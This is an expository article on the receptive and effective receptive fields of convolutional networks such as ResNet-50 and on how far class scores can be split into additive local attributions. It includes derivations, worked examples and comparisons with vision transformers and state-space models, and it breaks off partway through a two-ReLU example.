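# The effective receptive field of convolutional networks and the use of local attributions to summarise their decisions

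## What a convolutional classifier computes, and what it means to attribute its output

A convolutional neural network turns an image into numbers by computing the same small weighted sums at every position, layer after layer. A convolutional classifier outputs one score for each category on a fixed list, and its answer is the category with the highest score. Researchers applied such networks to character recognition in the 1990s. The networks became widely used after a deep one beat the best existing methods in the ImageNet image classification challenge (Dumoulin and Visin, *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, 2016).

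Each unit in the network depends on a bounded part of the image, called its receptive field. Some pixels in that field affect the unit far more than others, and the region with an appreciable effect is the effective receptive field. An attribution divides the network's output among the parts of its input. People would like to read a classifier's decision as a list of places in the image and their contributions, in which, for example, a bird's beak and comb count towards the predicted class and the grass counts slightly against it. Whether the network's computation supports such a list depends on how much of the image affects each unit's value and how the network combines those values.

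### From pixels to a class score

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced several networks, including ResNet-50, which is the example used here. Its input is an image of 224 × 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. The first layer is a convolution, which slides a kernel across the image. This kernel has a 7 × 7 block of weights for each colour. At each position, the layer multiplies every weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products to get one number. Dumoulin and Visin stress that each output depends on only a few inputs and that the same weights are used at every position. The operation is also linear, so doubling every pixel value doubles the result, apart from any added constant.

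The layer has 64 kernels, so it produces a vector of 64 numbers at each position. The whole grid of these vectors is a feature map, though many papers use the term for each of the 64 grids separately. The stride is the distance between consecutive positions of the kernel. With input size *i*, kernel size *k*, stride *s* and *p* rows of zeros added as padding on each side, the output has ⌊(*i* + 2*p* − *k*)/*s*⌋ + 1 positions per side. With a stride of 2 and a padding of 3, the 224 pixels per side become 112 positions.

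A non-linear step follows. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, write convolution and ReLU together as max(*w*·*x*, 0), where *x* is the piece of the input under the kernel and *w* holds the weights. Suppose a kernel has the weights −1, 0 and 1. Over three neighbouring pixels of brightness 2, 5 and 6, it yields 4, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Over the same pixels in reverse order, it yields −4, which the ReLU replaces with 0. The unit's output is therefore positive only where the image brightens from left to right. Without such non-linear steps, a stack of convolutions of any depth would be a single linear function.

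Pooling also slides a window over the grid, but it takes the maximum or average of the values in the window instead of a learned weighted sum. ResNet-50 has one max-pooling layer near the start, which reduces the grid to 56 × 56. Further convolutions then shrink it in steps to 7 × 7, while the vector at each position grows to 2,048 numbers. The network then averages each of these numbers over all 49 positions. This is global average pooling, which Lin and colleagues proposed as a replacement for the large fully connected layers that used to come at the end of such networks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their network had a test error of 10.41% with global average pooling, 11.59% with a fully connected layer instead, and 10.88% with a fully connected layer and dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting.

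A linear classifier turns the averages into one raw score per class, the logit. Let *f<sub>k</sub>*(*p*) be the *k*-th number at position *p* of the last feature map, *N* the number of positions, and *w<sub>c,k</sub>* and *b<sub>c</sub>* the weights and constant for class *c*. Then

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{c,k}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_p f_k(p) = b_c + \frac{1}{N}\sum_p \sum_k w_{c,k}\,f_k(p).$$

The second form changes only the order of addition, and it writes the logit exactly as an average of 49 position scores plus a constant. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) used this reordering, without the constant and the factor 1/*N*, to draw maps of the positions that raise a class score.

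The last step, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}.$$

Softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the second logit rises from 1 to 3, the first probability falls to about 0.26, even though the first logit is still 2. Each probability depends on the evidence for every class, so it is awkward to divide among image regions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, therefore explain the logit of one class. Not everyone does, and a heatmap for a probability can differ from one for the logit.

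### How much of the image stands behind one position

The 49 position scores would be scores of 49 image regions if each depended only on its own part of the picture. The receptive field of a unit is the region of the input image that can influence the unit at all. It follows from the layout of the layers alone, so one can compute it before any training. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its side length *r* for a network of *L* layers with kernel sizes *k<sub>l</sub>* and strides *s<sub>l</sub>*:

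$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i.$$

A layer with kernel size *k* widens the receptive field by *k* − 1 positions. In the first layer, each position is a pixel. In later layers, the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions is the product of all earlier strides, so each extra position widens the field by that many pixels. Pooling layers widen the field in the same way as convolutions. A ReLU acts on one number at a time, so its kernel size is effectively 1 and it adds nothing. Padding doesn't change the field's size, but near the border part of the field lies outside the image.

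In a stack of three 3 × 3 convolutions with stride 1, each layer adds 2 to the width *r* of the receptive field, so *r* = 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 and one unit in the third layer depends on a square of 7 × 7 pixels. If the first layer has a stride of 2 instead, it still adds 2, but the two later layers add 4 each, and the field is 11 pixels wide. A stride enlarges only what later layers contribute, so the field is 9 pixels wide if the second layer has the stride of 2, and 7 if the third does.

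The same sum for ResNet-50 gives a receptive field 483 pixels wide, the figure that Araujo and colleagues list. Starting from 1, the first 7 × 7 convolution adds 6 pixels, and the max pooling, which comes after a stride of 2, adds 4. Sixteen 3 × 3 convolutions follow in groups of 3, 4, 6 and 3. One step in these groups spans 4, 8, 16 and 32 input pixels respectively, so the groups add 24, 64, 192 and 192. The 1 × 1 convolutions between them add nothing, and the shortcuts that carry a block's input around it cannot widen the field. The image is only 224 pixels wide, and the offsets that Araujo and colleagues give for the network show that even a corner position's field covers all of it. Each of the 49 position scores can therefore change when any pixel changes.

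Older networks have receptive fields just below that size. In the same list, AlexNet's is 195 pixels and VGG-16's is 212, while ResNet-152's is 1,507. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2025) applies the same layer-by-layer rule to a network that reconstructs medical images, and finds receptive fields of 49, 143 and 331 pixels at depth settings of 1, 2 and 3.

Araujo and colleagues plotted ImageNet accuracy against receptive field size for a range of networks and found that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the size. They conjecture that high-level recognition requires a large receptive field. If so, any classifier with small fields would be much less accurate. The plot doesn't establish this because, as they point out, networks with larger fields also tended to be deeper and newer in other ways. Testing the conjecture requires comparing networks that differ in receptive field size and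 little else. BagNet, a ResNet-50 variant with small receptive fields, makes roughly that comparison possible.

These terms are used inconsistently in the literature. Le and Borji (2017), in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*, use "receptive field" only for a unit's connections to the layer just below, and "effective receptive field" for the region of the original image that can influence the unit. The more common usage follows *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), where the effective receptive field contains only the pixels with a non-negligible impact. Under that definition, the 483 pixels of ResNet-50 are an upper limit on the effective receptive field.

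### Attribution on a model small enough to check

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution as a list of numbers that gives each component of the input's contribution to the prediction, relative to a baseline. They require a baseline, which is a reference input that represents absence, because blaming an outcome on a cause means comparing the outcome with what would have happened without that cause. For object recognition, they suggest an all-black image.

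A linear model with three pixels as inputs is enough to show what is involved. Let

$$f(x) = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + 0.5x_3 + 1,$$

and let the pixels have brightness 4, 1 and 2. The output is 8 − 3 + 1 + 1 = 7. The natural attribution multiplies each weight by the distance of the pixel from its baseline value. Here it is for a black baseline (all pixels 0) and for a dark grey one (all pixels 1).

| | Weight | Brightness | Contribution against black | Contribution against grey |
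|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Pixel 2 | −3 | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| Pixel 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sum of contributions | | | 6 | 6.5 |
| Output at the baseline | | | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 7 | 7 |

In both columns, the contributions add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline, a property called completeness. Both columns are correct, but pixel 2 counts against the class in one and contributes nothing in the other, because there it has the same brightness as the baseline. Attributions depend on the baseline, so they are hard to interpret when it isn't stated, even for a model this simple.

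Another common choice is the average input. For linear models with independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, arrive at the same rule with the average in the baseline's place: weight times the input's distance from its mean. (They print the model's constant *b* as the starting value, but for the sum to come out right it has to be the model's output at the average input.)

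They also supply the general form of an additive attribution. Split the input into *M* parts and let *z<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if part *i* is present and 0 if its baseline value replaces it. An additive attribution describes the output as

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z_i,$$

where *φ<sub>i</sub>* is the number given to part *i* and *φ*<sub>0</sub> is the starting value. For the three-pixel model this formula is right for all eight combinations of present and absent pixels. Against black, pixels 1 and 2 without pixel 3 should give 1 + 8 − 3 = 6, and the model does output 6.

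Completeness requires much less than that, because it concerns only the full input and the baseline. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> at the point (1, 1). Against a baseline of (0, 0), two standard methods credit each input with ½, and these attributions add up to the output of 1. But removing either input lowers the output to 0, whereas subtracting that input's attribution would give ½. The two inputs contribute only jointly, which no pair of separate numbers can express.

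Completeness does not determine a unique attribution either. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two complete methods on the smaller of two inputs, min(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>), at the point (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). Their own method, integrated gradients, adds up the function's rate of change along the straight line from baseline to input and gives all the credit to *x*<sub>1</sub>. The Shapley value, which averages the effect of adding an input over all orders in which the inputs could be added, gives each input ½. They say that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective. For a linear model the two methods agree, because both give each input its weight times its difference from the baseline.

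### Two meanings of "local"

Writers on attribution use "local" in two senses that are easily confused. A local explanation concerns one input. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) ask that an explanation match the model's behaviour near that input, and they warn that features that matter there may not matter to the model overall. A local feature, by contrast, is one contained in a small region of the image.

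Their method, LIME, is local in both senses. It cuts one image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of them, records the classifier's output each time, and fits a linear model with one weight per superpixel. But an explanation can be local in only one sense. A rule such as "patches with this feather texture always raise the score for hen" concerns small regions but holds for every image. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. The tint explains its decision on a single photograph, but a list of superpixels present or absent cannot convey that explanation.

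Both senses apply to a convolutional classifier, and the question is when we can report its decision on an image as a list of image regions with numbers that add up to the score. This is trivial for the three-pixel model, because each term in its sum contains only one pixel. ResNet-50's score is an exact sum over 49 positions, but the whole image can influence every term. How far the simple case applies to real networks depends on two properties, limited receptive fields and piecewise linearity. With limited receptive fields, each term depends only on a known patch of the image. Networks of convolutions, ReLUs and pooling are piecewise linear, so near almost any image they compute a fixed linear function plus a constant.

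## How much of its receptive field a unit actually uses

ResNet-50's receptive field of 483 pixels includes every pixel that can influence a unit in its last feature map, however weakly. A pixel at the edge of the field counts as much towards the 483 as one at the centre, even if the central pixel affects the unit's value millions of times more strongly. If nearly all the influence came from a small area around the centre, the 49 position scores would nearly be scores of 49 patches.

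*Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Wenjie Luo and three colleagues at the University of Toronto, turned this into something measurable. Let *x<sub>i,j</sub>* be the input pixel at position (*i*, *j*) and *y*<sub>0,0</sub> the unit in the middle of the output. The influence of the pixel on the unit is the partial derivative

$$\frac{\partial y_{0,0}}{\partial x_{i,j}},$$

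which is the change in the unit's value per unit of change in the pixel, for very small changes. The effective receptive field, or ERF, is the region of pixels whose influence is not negligible. In a network with ReLUs the derivative depends on the image as well as the weights, so most of the results concern averages over many inputs.

Ordinary training software can compute all these derivatives at once. During training, backpropagation starts from the derivatives of an error measure with respect to the outputs and works down through the layers by the chain rule. To obtain an ERF, one replaces those starting derivatives with a 1 at the central output unit and a 0 at every other unit, then runs the same procedure down to the pixels. Later work has kept this method. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) write in *Unveiling the Spatial-temporal Effective Receptive Fields of Spiking Neural Networks*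 that most studies use the central unit because it gives a symmetric reference that makes plots comparable.

### Why the influence forms a bell curve

A pixel influences a unit through every chain of connections between them, and central pixels have far more of these chains than those at the edge. In a one-dimensional network with two layers of width-3 kernels whose weights are all 1, the output unit adds up three units of the layer below, and each of those adds up three pixels. The five pixels of the receptive field therefore enter the total 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 times. With a third layer, the receptive field has seven pixels, which enter 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 times.

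Backpropagation arrives at the same numbers from the other end. It starts with a one-pixel signal *u*, which is 1 at the central position and 0 elsewhere, and each layer convolves the signal with its kernel *v*. After *n* layers, the gradient on the pixels is

$$o = u * \underbrace{v * v * \cdots * v}_{n}.$$

A square kernel of ones is the product of a horizontal and a vertical row of ones, so the two-dimensional result is a product of two such curves and one dimension is enough for the analysis. The Fourier transform turns convolutions into products. For a kernel of width *k*, the transform of *o* is

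$$\left(\sum_{m=0}^{k-1} e^{-j\omega m}\right)^{n},$$

where *j* is the imaginary unit and *ω* the frequency, and the influence *o*(*t*) of pixel *t* is the coefficient of *e*<sup>−*jωt*</sup> when one multiplies out the power. With *k* = 2 the bracket is 1 + *e*<sup>−*jω*</sup>, so the influences are the binomial coefficients, the *n*-th row of Pascal's triangle. These approach a bell curve as *n* grows.

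For wider kernels and unequal weights, Luo and colleagues treat the weights as probabilities. Suppose *w*(0), …, *w*(*k* − 1) are non-negative and add up to 1, and let *X* be a random step that takes the value *m* with probability *w*(*m*). Then *o*(*t*) is exactly the probability that *n* independent steps add up to *t*. A pixel's influence is therefore the chance that a walk from the output unit down to the image, taking one such sideways step at each layer, ends at that pixel.

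The central limit theorem says that the sum of many independent steps is roughly Gaussian, with variance *n* Var[*X*]. If all weights equal 1/*k*, the standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}.$$

In a network of *n* stride-1 convolutional layers with kernels *k* pixels wide, a unit's receptive field is *n*(*k* − 1) + 1 pixels wide, so it grows in proportion to the number of layers. The standard deviation of the effective receptive field (ERF) grows only in proportion to √*n*, because the steps to the left and right along a path through the layers largely cancel. As the network gets deeper, the ERF therefore gets wider in pixels, but its share of the receptive field shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*.

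### Twenty layers of 3 × 3 convolutions

With *n* = 20, *k* = 3 and stride 1, the receptive field is 1 + 20 × 2 = 41 pixels wide. Each step of the walk is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its variance is (9 − 1)/12 = 2/3. Twenty steps have a variance of 13.3 and a standard deviation of about 3.7 pixels. Roughly 95% of the influence along the line falls within two standard deviations of the centre, a span of about 15 pixels. The other 26 pixels account for the remaining 5%. In one dimension, 377,379,369 paths lead to the central pixel and one leads to each of the two outermost pixels.

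The contrast is sharper in two dimensions, because a 15 × 15 pixel square covers only 13% of a 41 × 41 field. Here is the same calculation for the four depths at which Luo and colleagues plotted simulated ERFs.

| Layers of 3 × 3 convolutions | Receptive field (pixels) | Standard deviation | Span of two standard deviations each side | Share of the width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | 1.8 | 7.3 | 66% |
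| 10 | 21 | 2.6 | 10.3 | 49% |
| 20 | 41 | 3.7 | 14.6 | 36% |
| 40 | 81 | 5.2 | 20.7 | 26% |

Widening the kernels enlarges the effective receptive field more than adding layers does. Four layers with kernels of width 11 also have a receptive field of 41 pixels, but their standard deviation is 6.3 and the corresponding span is 25 pixels instead of 15. A single layer with a kernel of width 41 and equal weights uses all 41 pixels equally.

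### What the derivation assumes

Just after initialisation, a network's weights are random with a mean of zero, so some are negative and cannot be treated as probabilities. The average gradient is then zero at every pixel, and the bell curve describes the variance of the gradient instead. If the weights are independent with variance *C*, the variance of the gradient at a position is *C* times the sum of the variances at the *k* × *k* positions it connects to in the layer above. This is again a convolution with a kernel of ones, so the variance has the shape derived above, multiplied by *C<sup>n</sup>*.

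The measured width depends on whether one plots squared gradients or typical gradient size. The typical size of a gradient is the square root of its variance, and the square root of a Gaussian curve is a Gaussian √2 times as wide. For the twenty-layer network with random weights, the standard deviation of the curve is 3.7 pixels for squared gradients and 5.2 pixels for typical gradient size.

A trained network meets neither condition, because its weights are not independent random draws and many are negative. Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, studied eight filter shapes that summarise the learned kernels of ConvNeXt V2, a recent convolutional network. Six of the eight resemble first derivatives, with positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other. Luo and colleagues left the theory for negative weights to future work, but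 reported that its conclusions still held reasonably well in their experiments. This may be because the sizes of the combined weights can still peak in the middle. For example, applying the kernel (−1, 0, 1) twice gives 1, 0, −2, 0, 1. But paths of opposite sign can also cancel, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

The derivation also assumes the same kernel in every layer or, for random weights, the same variance in every layer up to a constant factor. The convergence is only in distribution, which means that the share of influence up to a given position approaches the Gaussian value, but single pixels can deviate from the Gaussian, especially far from the centre. At the outermost pixel of the twenty-layer network, the Gaussian formula gives more than a hundred times the true influence, though both numbers are tiny. The Gaussian is therefore useful for finding where most of the influence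 lies, but not for estimating the exact weight of remote pixels.

### ReLUs, strides, dilation and shortcuts

In the backward pass, a ReLU acts as a gate, multiplying the gradient by 1 where its input was positive and by 0 elsewhere. Luo and colleagues assume that the inputs are symmetric around zero, so each gate is open half the time, and that the gates are independent of the weights and of the gradients from the layers above. Each layer then multiplies the variance by one additional constant. They give this constant as 1/4, the variance of the gate, but it should be the gate's second moment (the average of its square), which is 1/2. The error doesn't affect the result, because the constant is the same for all pixels and the Gaussian shape remains.

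The independence assumption is more doubtful, because the weights that carry the gradient also affect which gates open. In simulations with ReLUs and random weights, the averaged ERFs were close to Gaussian, but less so than without ReLUs. Part of the irregularity arises because the central output unit is often exactly zero, in which case no gradient passes through it and that run's plot is blank. Averaging over 100 runs instead of 20 gave smoother bell shapes.

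Dropout, which switches off random units during training, does not change the shape. Sigmoid and tanh, two older non-linear functions, behave almost linearly while the weights are small, so the analysis applies to them at initialisation but is hard to extend once training makes the weights larger.

Strides enlarge the ERF by lengthening the steps of the random walk. After a layer with stride 2, one step in any later layer spans two pixels, so its variance is four times as large. If the tenth of the twenty layers has a stride of 2, the total variance rises from 13.3 to 33.3 and the standard deviation from 3.7 to 5.8 pixels. The receptive field also grows, from 41 to 61 pixels, so two standard deviations on each side still cover a little over a third of it. Dilated convolutions, which leave gaps between the pixels under the kernel, similarly lengthen the steps. Luo and colleagues started from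 a network of 15 ordinary convolutions and replaced three of them, first with stride-2 convolutions and then with convolutions dilated by factors of 2, 4 and 8. Both changes enlarged the ERF considerably, and dilation gave it a rectangular outline.

Skip connections, the shortcuts around the blocks of a ResNet, make the ERF smaller because a shortcut acts as a step of length zero. Suppose a width-3 kernel with equal weights and a shortcut around it contribute equally. The walk then moves left or right with probability 1/6 each instead of 1/3, and the variance per layer falls from 2/3 to 1/3. After twenty such layers, the standard deviation is 2.6 pixels instead of 3.7, while the receptive field is still 41 pixels wide.

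ResNet-50 combines strides with shortcuts. Adding up the step variances of its layers while ignoring the shortcuts gives a standard deviation of about 57 pixels, so two standard deviations on each side span about 230 pixels of the 483-pixel receptive field. With equally weighted shortcuts around every block, the span falls to about 160 pixels. These are rough figures for an idealised network, since more than 60% of the variance comes from the last three 3 × 3 convolutions, and three steps are too few to produce a bell curve. Even so, 160 pixels is most of the width of the image, so the arithmetic alone does not justify treating the 49 position scores as scores of small patches.

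### Measurements on random and trained networks

To test the square-root law, Luo and colleagues built networks of different depths, fed them random inputs and averaged each result over 20 runs. They counted a pixel as part of the ERF if its value exceeded 4.55% of the value at the centre, and measured the ERF's size as the square root of the number of such pixels. On logarithmic axes, the size rose with depth with a slope of 0.56, where the theory predicts 0.5. The ratio of the ERF to the receptive field fell with a slope of −0.43, against a prediction of −0.5. Because the receptive field grows almost in proportion to depth, the two slopes must differ by about 1, so they provide only one test of the theory. The fit is good, but the networks tested were much like those the theory describes.

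Luo and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10, whose photographs are 32 pixels wide. The network had 17 residual blocks and no pooling or strides, and it reached a test accuracy of 89%. Units in its last convolutional layer have a receptive field 74 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the image. Their ERF grew a good deal during training but still didn't fill the image.

The other network was trained on the CamVid dataset to label every region of a street scene. It has 16 residual blocks and four stages that each halve the resolution, and its receptive field is 505 pixels wide. The diameter of the ERF grew from about 100 pixels before training to almost 150 afterwards, or from about 20% of the receptive field's width to about 30%. A wide view is useful in such tasks for telling road from pavement or wall.

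Training can enlarge an ERF by half, and a formula based on random weights cannot predict by how much. Luo and colleagues suspected that the usual initialisation starts networks off with ERFs that are too small, so they tried giving the outer weights of each kernel a larger scale than the central ones. Training was 30% faster in a few runs on CIFAR-10, but the benefit was not consistent. A deep stack of such layers produces a Gaussian ERF whatever the weights within the kernel, which affect only its width.

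### Large kernels, transformers and state-space models

Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WBMM*, trace the growth in kernel width from 7 in ConvNeXt to 13 in UniRepLKNet, 31 in RepLKNet, 51 in SLaK and 101 in PeLK. Networks with very wide kernels do not necessarily have much larger ERFs. The ERF of a plain stack grows in proportion to kernel width when the weights are equal, but in general it depends on Var[*X*], the spread of the weights, which is small for a wide kernel with nearly all its weight in the middle.

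In a network by Song and colleagues, a layer combines all positions within a window, using one learned weight for each relative offset. The average size of these weights falls by over 90% within a distance of two positions, although nothing in the training procedure favours nearby positions. Doubling the windows from 7 × 7 to 14 × 14 throughout the network also did not improve segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel. The score for overlap between predicted and true regions was 48.0% with the small windows and 47.9% with the large ones. This evidence is indirect, because it concerns the weights of single layers in a windowed design and not gradients through a whole network of wide convolutions. Still, it suggests that kernel width is an unreliable guide to ERF size.

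Vision transformers replace convolution with attention. They split the image into patches, represent each patch by a vector called a token, and compute each new token as a weighted sum over the image's tokens, with weights that depend on the image. State-space models such as Mamba process the tokens in sequence and update a running summary. Khadka and Santosh (2026), in *MFil-Mamba*, plotted ERFs for several networks of these kinds and for ResNet-50, whose ERF they describe as highly localised. Their descriptions of the other ERFs are below, with the ImageNet accuracies they list for the same models.

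| Model | How it combines positions | ERF as described | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | Attention over the whole image | Global, with a central peak | 79.8% |
| Swin-T | Attention within windows | Local | 81.3% |
| VMamba-T | State-space model, four scan directions | Global, with a cross-shaped pattern | 82.6% |
| MambaVision-T2 | State-space model and attention | Mostly local | 82.7% |
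| MFil-Mamba-T | State-space model on filtered copies of the features | Global and smooth, with a strong centre | 83.2% |

Khadka and Santosh report no ERF sizes, so "local" and "global" are visual judgements from the plots. The last row is their own model, and they connect its accuracy with its broad, smooth ERF. The other rows give little support for this connection. The mostly local MambaVision-T2 is as accurate as the global VMamba-T and clearly more accurate than the global DeiT-S. The models also differ in size, from 22 to 35 million parameters, and in other parts of their design. MambaVision-T2's measured ERF is mostly local even though its attention layers connect distant parts of the image.

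In a state-space model, the order of reading can shape the ERF. At each token, the model multiplies its running summary by a matrix *A* and adds the new token multiplied by a matrix *B*. A third matrix, *C*, turns the summary into the output. If the summary starts at zero, the output at step *t* is

$$y_t = C_t \sum_{s=1}^{t} \left(A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{s+1}\right) B_s\, x_s,$$

where *x<sub>s</sub>* is the token at step *s* and the bracket drops out for *s* = *t*. All three matrices depend on the input. An output can depend on any earlier token, with an influence that passes through the product of the intervening *A* matrices, but it cannot depend on a later one. Yoshimura, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *SF-Mamba*, made this visible with squared gradients, measured partway through the network, before any attention layer. In MambaVision, which reads the image in one direction only, the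 central unit received nothing from the lower part of the image beyond the reach of the convolutions. This gap comes from the receptive field itself and no training could close it at that depth.

VMamba avoids the problem by scanning in four directions, which is slow. SF-Mamba adds one token at the start of the sequence and one at the end, and swaps them after every block so that a summary gathered at the end is available at the start of the next block. The ERF then extended in both directions with similar strength. Adding the two tokens to the same network raised ImageNet accuracy only from 82.2% to 82.5%, but raised the segmentation score on ADE20K, a set of labelled scenes, from 46.0% to 47.2%. Segmentation labels each position separately and should benefit more from distant context.

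Convolutions can also narrow the ERF of a transformer. Zhang and colleagues compared ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, with a spiking counterpart, whose units communicate through all-or-nothing pulses over several time steps. They found that the spiking network had a markedly narrower ERF, with more of the influence near the centre, and attributed the difference to the convolutional layers that the spiking version uses to split the image into patches. But they averaged their measurements over 60 inputs of random noise. Attention weights depend on the input, so a transformer's ERF on photographs may differ from its ERF on noise.

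### Layers that leave no fixed bound

For a stack of convolutions, one can name pixels that have no influence on a given unit under any circumstances. A single layer that mixes the whole image removes this guarantee. In an attention layer, the new vector at position *p* is

$$y(p) = \sum_q a(p,q)\, v(q),$$

where *v*(*q*) is computed from the features at position *q* and the weights *a*(*p*, *q*) come from a softmax. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so every position contributes to every other. Training may make most of the weights tiny, but a different image can make any of them large.

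Two other kinds of layer have the same effect in networks that are otherwise convolutional, because they make the value at each position depend on a factor computed from the whole image. A squeeze-and-excitation layer averages each channel (one of the numbers in the feature vector) over all positions, feeds the averages into a small network, and multiplies each channel by the factor the network outputs for it. Global response normalisation, used in ConvNeXt V2, measures each channel's overall strength across the image, compares it with the average strength of all channels, and rescales the channel accordingly.

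In a ConvNeXt V2 block, distant features can influence every point, because one normalisation layer rescales each point by a factor that changes when distant features change. Lindeberg and colleagues write that the convolution is the only operation in the block that filters spatially and that all later operations act at single points, which is accurate only for the weighted sums over neighbouring pixels. The block's layer normalisation does not add distant influence, because it works across the channels of one position. Neither does the batch normalisation in ResNet-50, which applies fixed constants once training is over.

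Influence of this kind barely shows in an ERF plot. On a feature map of 56 × 56 positions, a change at one position moves the channel average by only 1/3,136 of that change, which would fall below most thresholds. But if a tint or a change in lighting shifts all positions together, the average moves by the full amount, and the factor derived from it changes too. A network meant to have strictly local units therefore cannot include such layers, however small its ERF appears.

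### Reading an ERF plot

Some published figures for an "effective receptive field" come from the network's architecture rather than from gradients. Le and Borji use the term for the theoretical field and give 400 pixels for a network that estimates body poses, a number computed from kernel sizes and strides alone. Song and colleagues likewise say variants of SLaK have an effective receptive field of 51, which is the width of the kernel.

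When an ERF size is calculated from gradients, it depends on how small a gradient must be to count as negligible. Luo and colleagues use one standard deviation as the size in their theory, two standard deviations on the paper's poster, and a cutoff of 4.55% of the central value in their experiments. The last two differ, because a Gaussian is still at 13.5% of its peak at two standard deviations and falls to 4.55% only at 2.5. They seem equivalent because about 4.55% of a Gaussian's total lies beyond two standard deviations. For the twenty-layer network with equal weights, the square root of the ERF's area is about 13 pixels with a threshold of 13.5%, 16 with 4.55%, 20 with 1% and 24 with 0.1%.

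The pixels outside the threshold can also matter together. A circle with a radius of two standard deviations contains about 86% of a two-dimensional Gaussian. In the twenty-layer network, the remaining 14% is spread over some 1,500 pixels, each of which looks negligible. Treating a unit as a function of its central patch ignores these pixels, and the resulting error has to be measured on actual classifiers.

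Most ERF plots are averages over inputs, and their shape depends on the averaging method. Averaging signed gradients lets positive and negative values cancel, while squaring them first gives the largest values more weight and makes the field look narrower. An average can also hide differences between images. The open ReLU gates may connect a unit mainly to the left of its receptive field for one photograph and mainly to the right for another, so the ERF for a single image can have a shape that the averaged plot doesn't show.

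Derivatives describe only very small changes. Take the unit max(*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> − 5, 0) at the point (3, 1). Its value and both derivatives are 0, so an ERF computed there is empty, but raising *x*<sub>1</sub> from 3 to 6 changes the output to 2. Similarly, in max pooling only the largest value in the window has a non-zero derivative, but if that value is removed, the second largest determines the output. Covering part of an image with a black square is a large change, so its effect can differ greatly from the effect estimated from the gradients.

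An ERF plot usually shows the receptive field of one unit in the middle of the last feature map, whereas the class score is an average over all positions of that map. The gradient of the score with respect to the pixels can therefore cover the whole image even if each unit responds only to a small patch. A plain sum of patch scores would also produce a broad gradient map, so such a map doesn't show that the network relates distant parts of the image to each other.

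## How a piecewise-linear network splits its output into a sum

An ERF plot uses derivatives to show roughly which parts of the input influence a unit. In networks of convolutions, ReLUs and pooling layers, derivatives also split the class score into an exact sum. The score for an image equals the sum of each input value multiplied by the derivative of the score with respect to that value, plus one constant. This holds for receptive fields of any size.

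### Fixing the on/off pattern

For a given image, each ReLU is either on, and passes its input through, or off, and outputs zero. Once the pattern is known, one can replace every ReLU by a multiplication by 1 or 0, and only linear steps remain. Let *h<sub>l</sub>* be the outputs of layer *l*, *W<sub>l</sub>* its weights and *b<sub>l</sub>* its added constants, or biases. Let *D<sub>l</sub>*(*x*) be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on for the image *x* and a 0 for each unit that is off. Then

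$$h_l = D_l(x)\,(W_l h_{l-1} + b_l), \qquad h_0 = x.$$

For two such layers and output weights *v*, multiplying out gives

$$f(x) = \underbrace{v^\top D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1}_{w(x)^\top}\, x \;+\; \underbrace{v^\top D_2 W_2 D_1 b_1 + v^\top D_2 b_2}_{b(x)}.$$

Deeper networks have more factors and more bias terms, but the form is always *f*(*x*) = *w*(*x*)·*x* + *b*(*x*).

The other layers of ResNet-50 before the softmax also fit this scheme. Convolutions, average pooling, shortcuts and, after training, batch normalisation are linear apart from added constants. Max pooling selects one value from each window, so for a fixed selection it multiplies its input by a matrix of zeros and ones. The softmax is not piecewise linear, so the sum describes a logit and not a probability.

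A linear region is a set of inputs that share the same pattern, and so the same *w* and *b*. Inside a region, *w* is the gradient of *f*. A network with *n* ReLUs has at most 2<sup>*n*</sup> patterns, and ResNet-50 has 64 × 112 × 112 = 802,816 ReLUs in its first layer alone, so a photograph can lie very close to a boundary between regions. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, point out that deep ReLU networks can compute every continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces, each with its own constant, and no other functions.

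A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is small enough to show every region:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

Let A be the unit that computes ReLU(2*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>) and B the unit that computes ReLU(*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> − 1).

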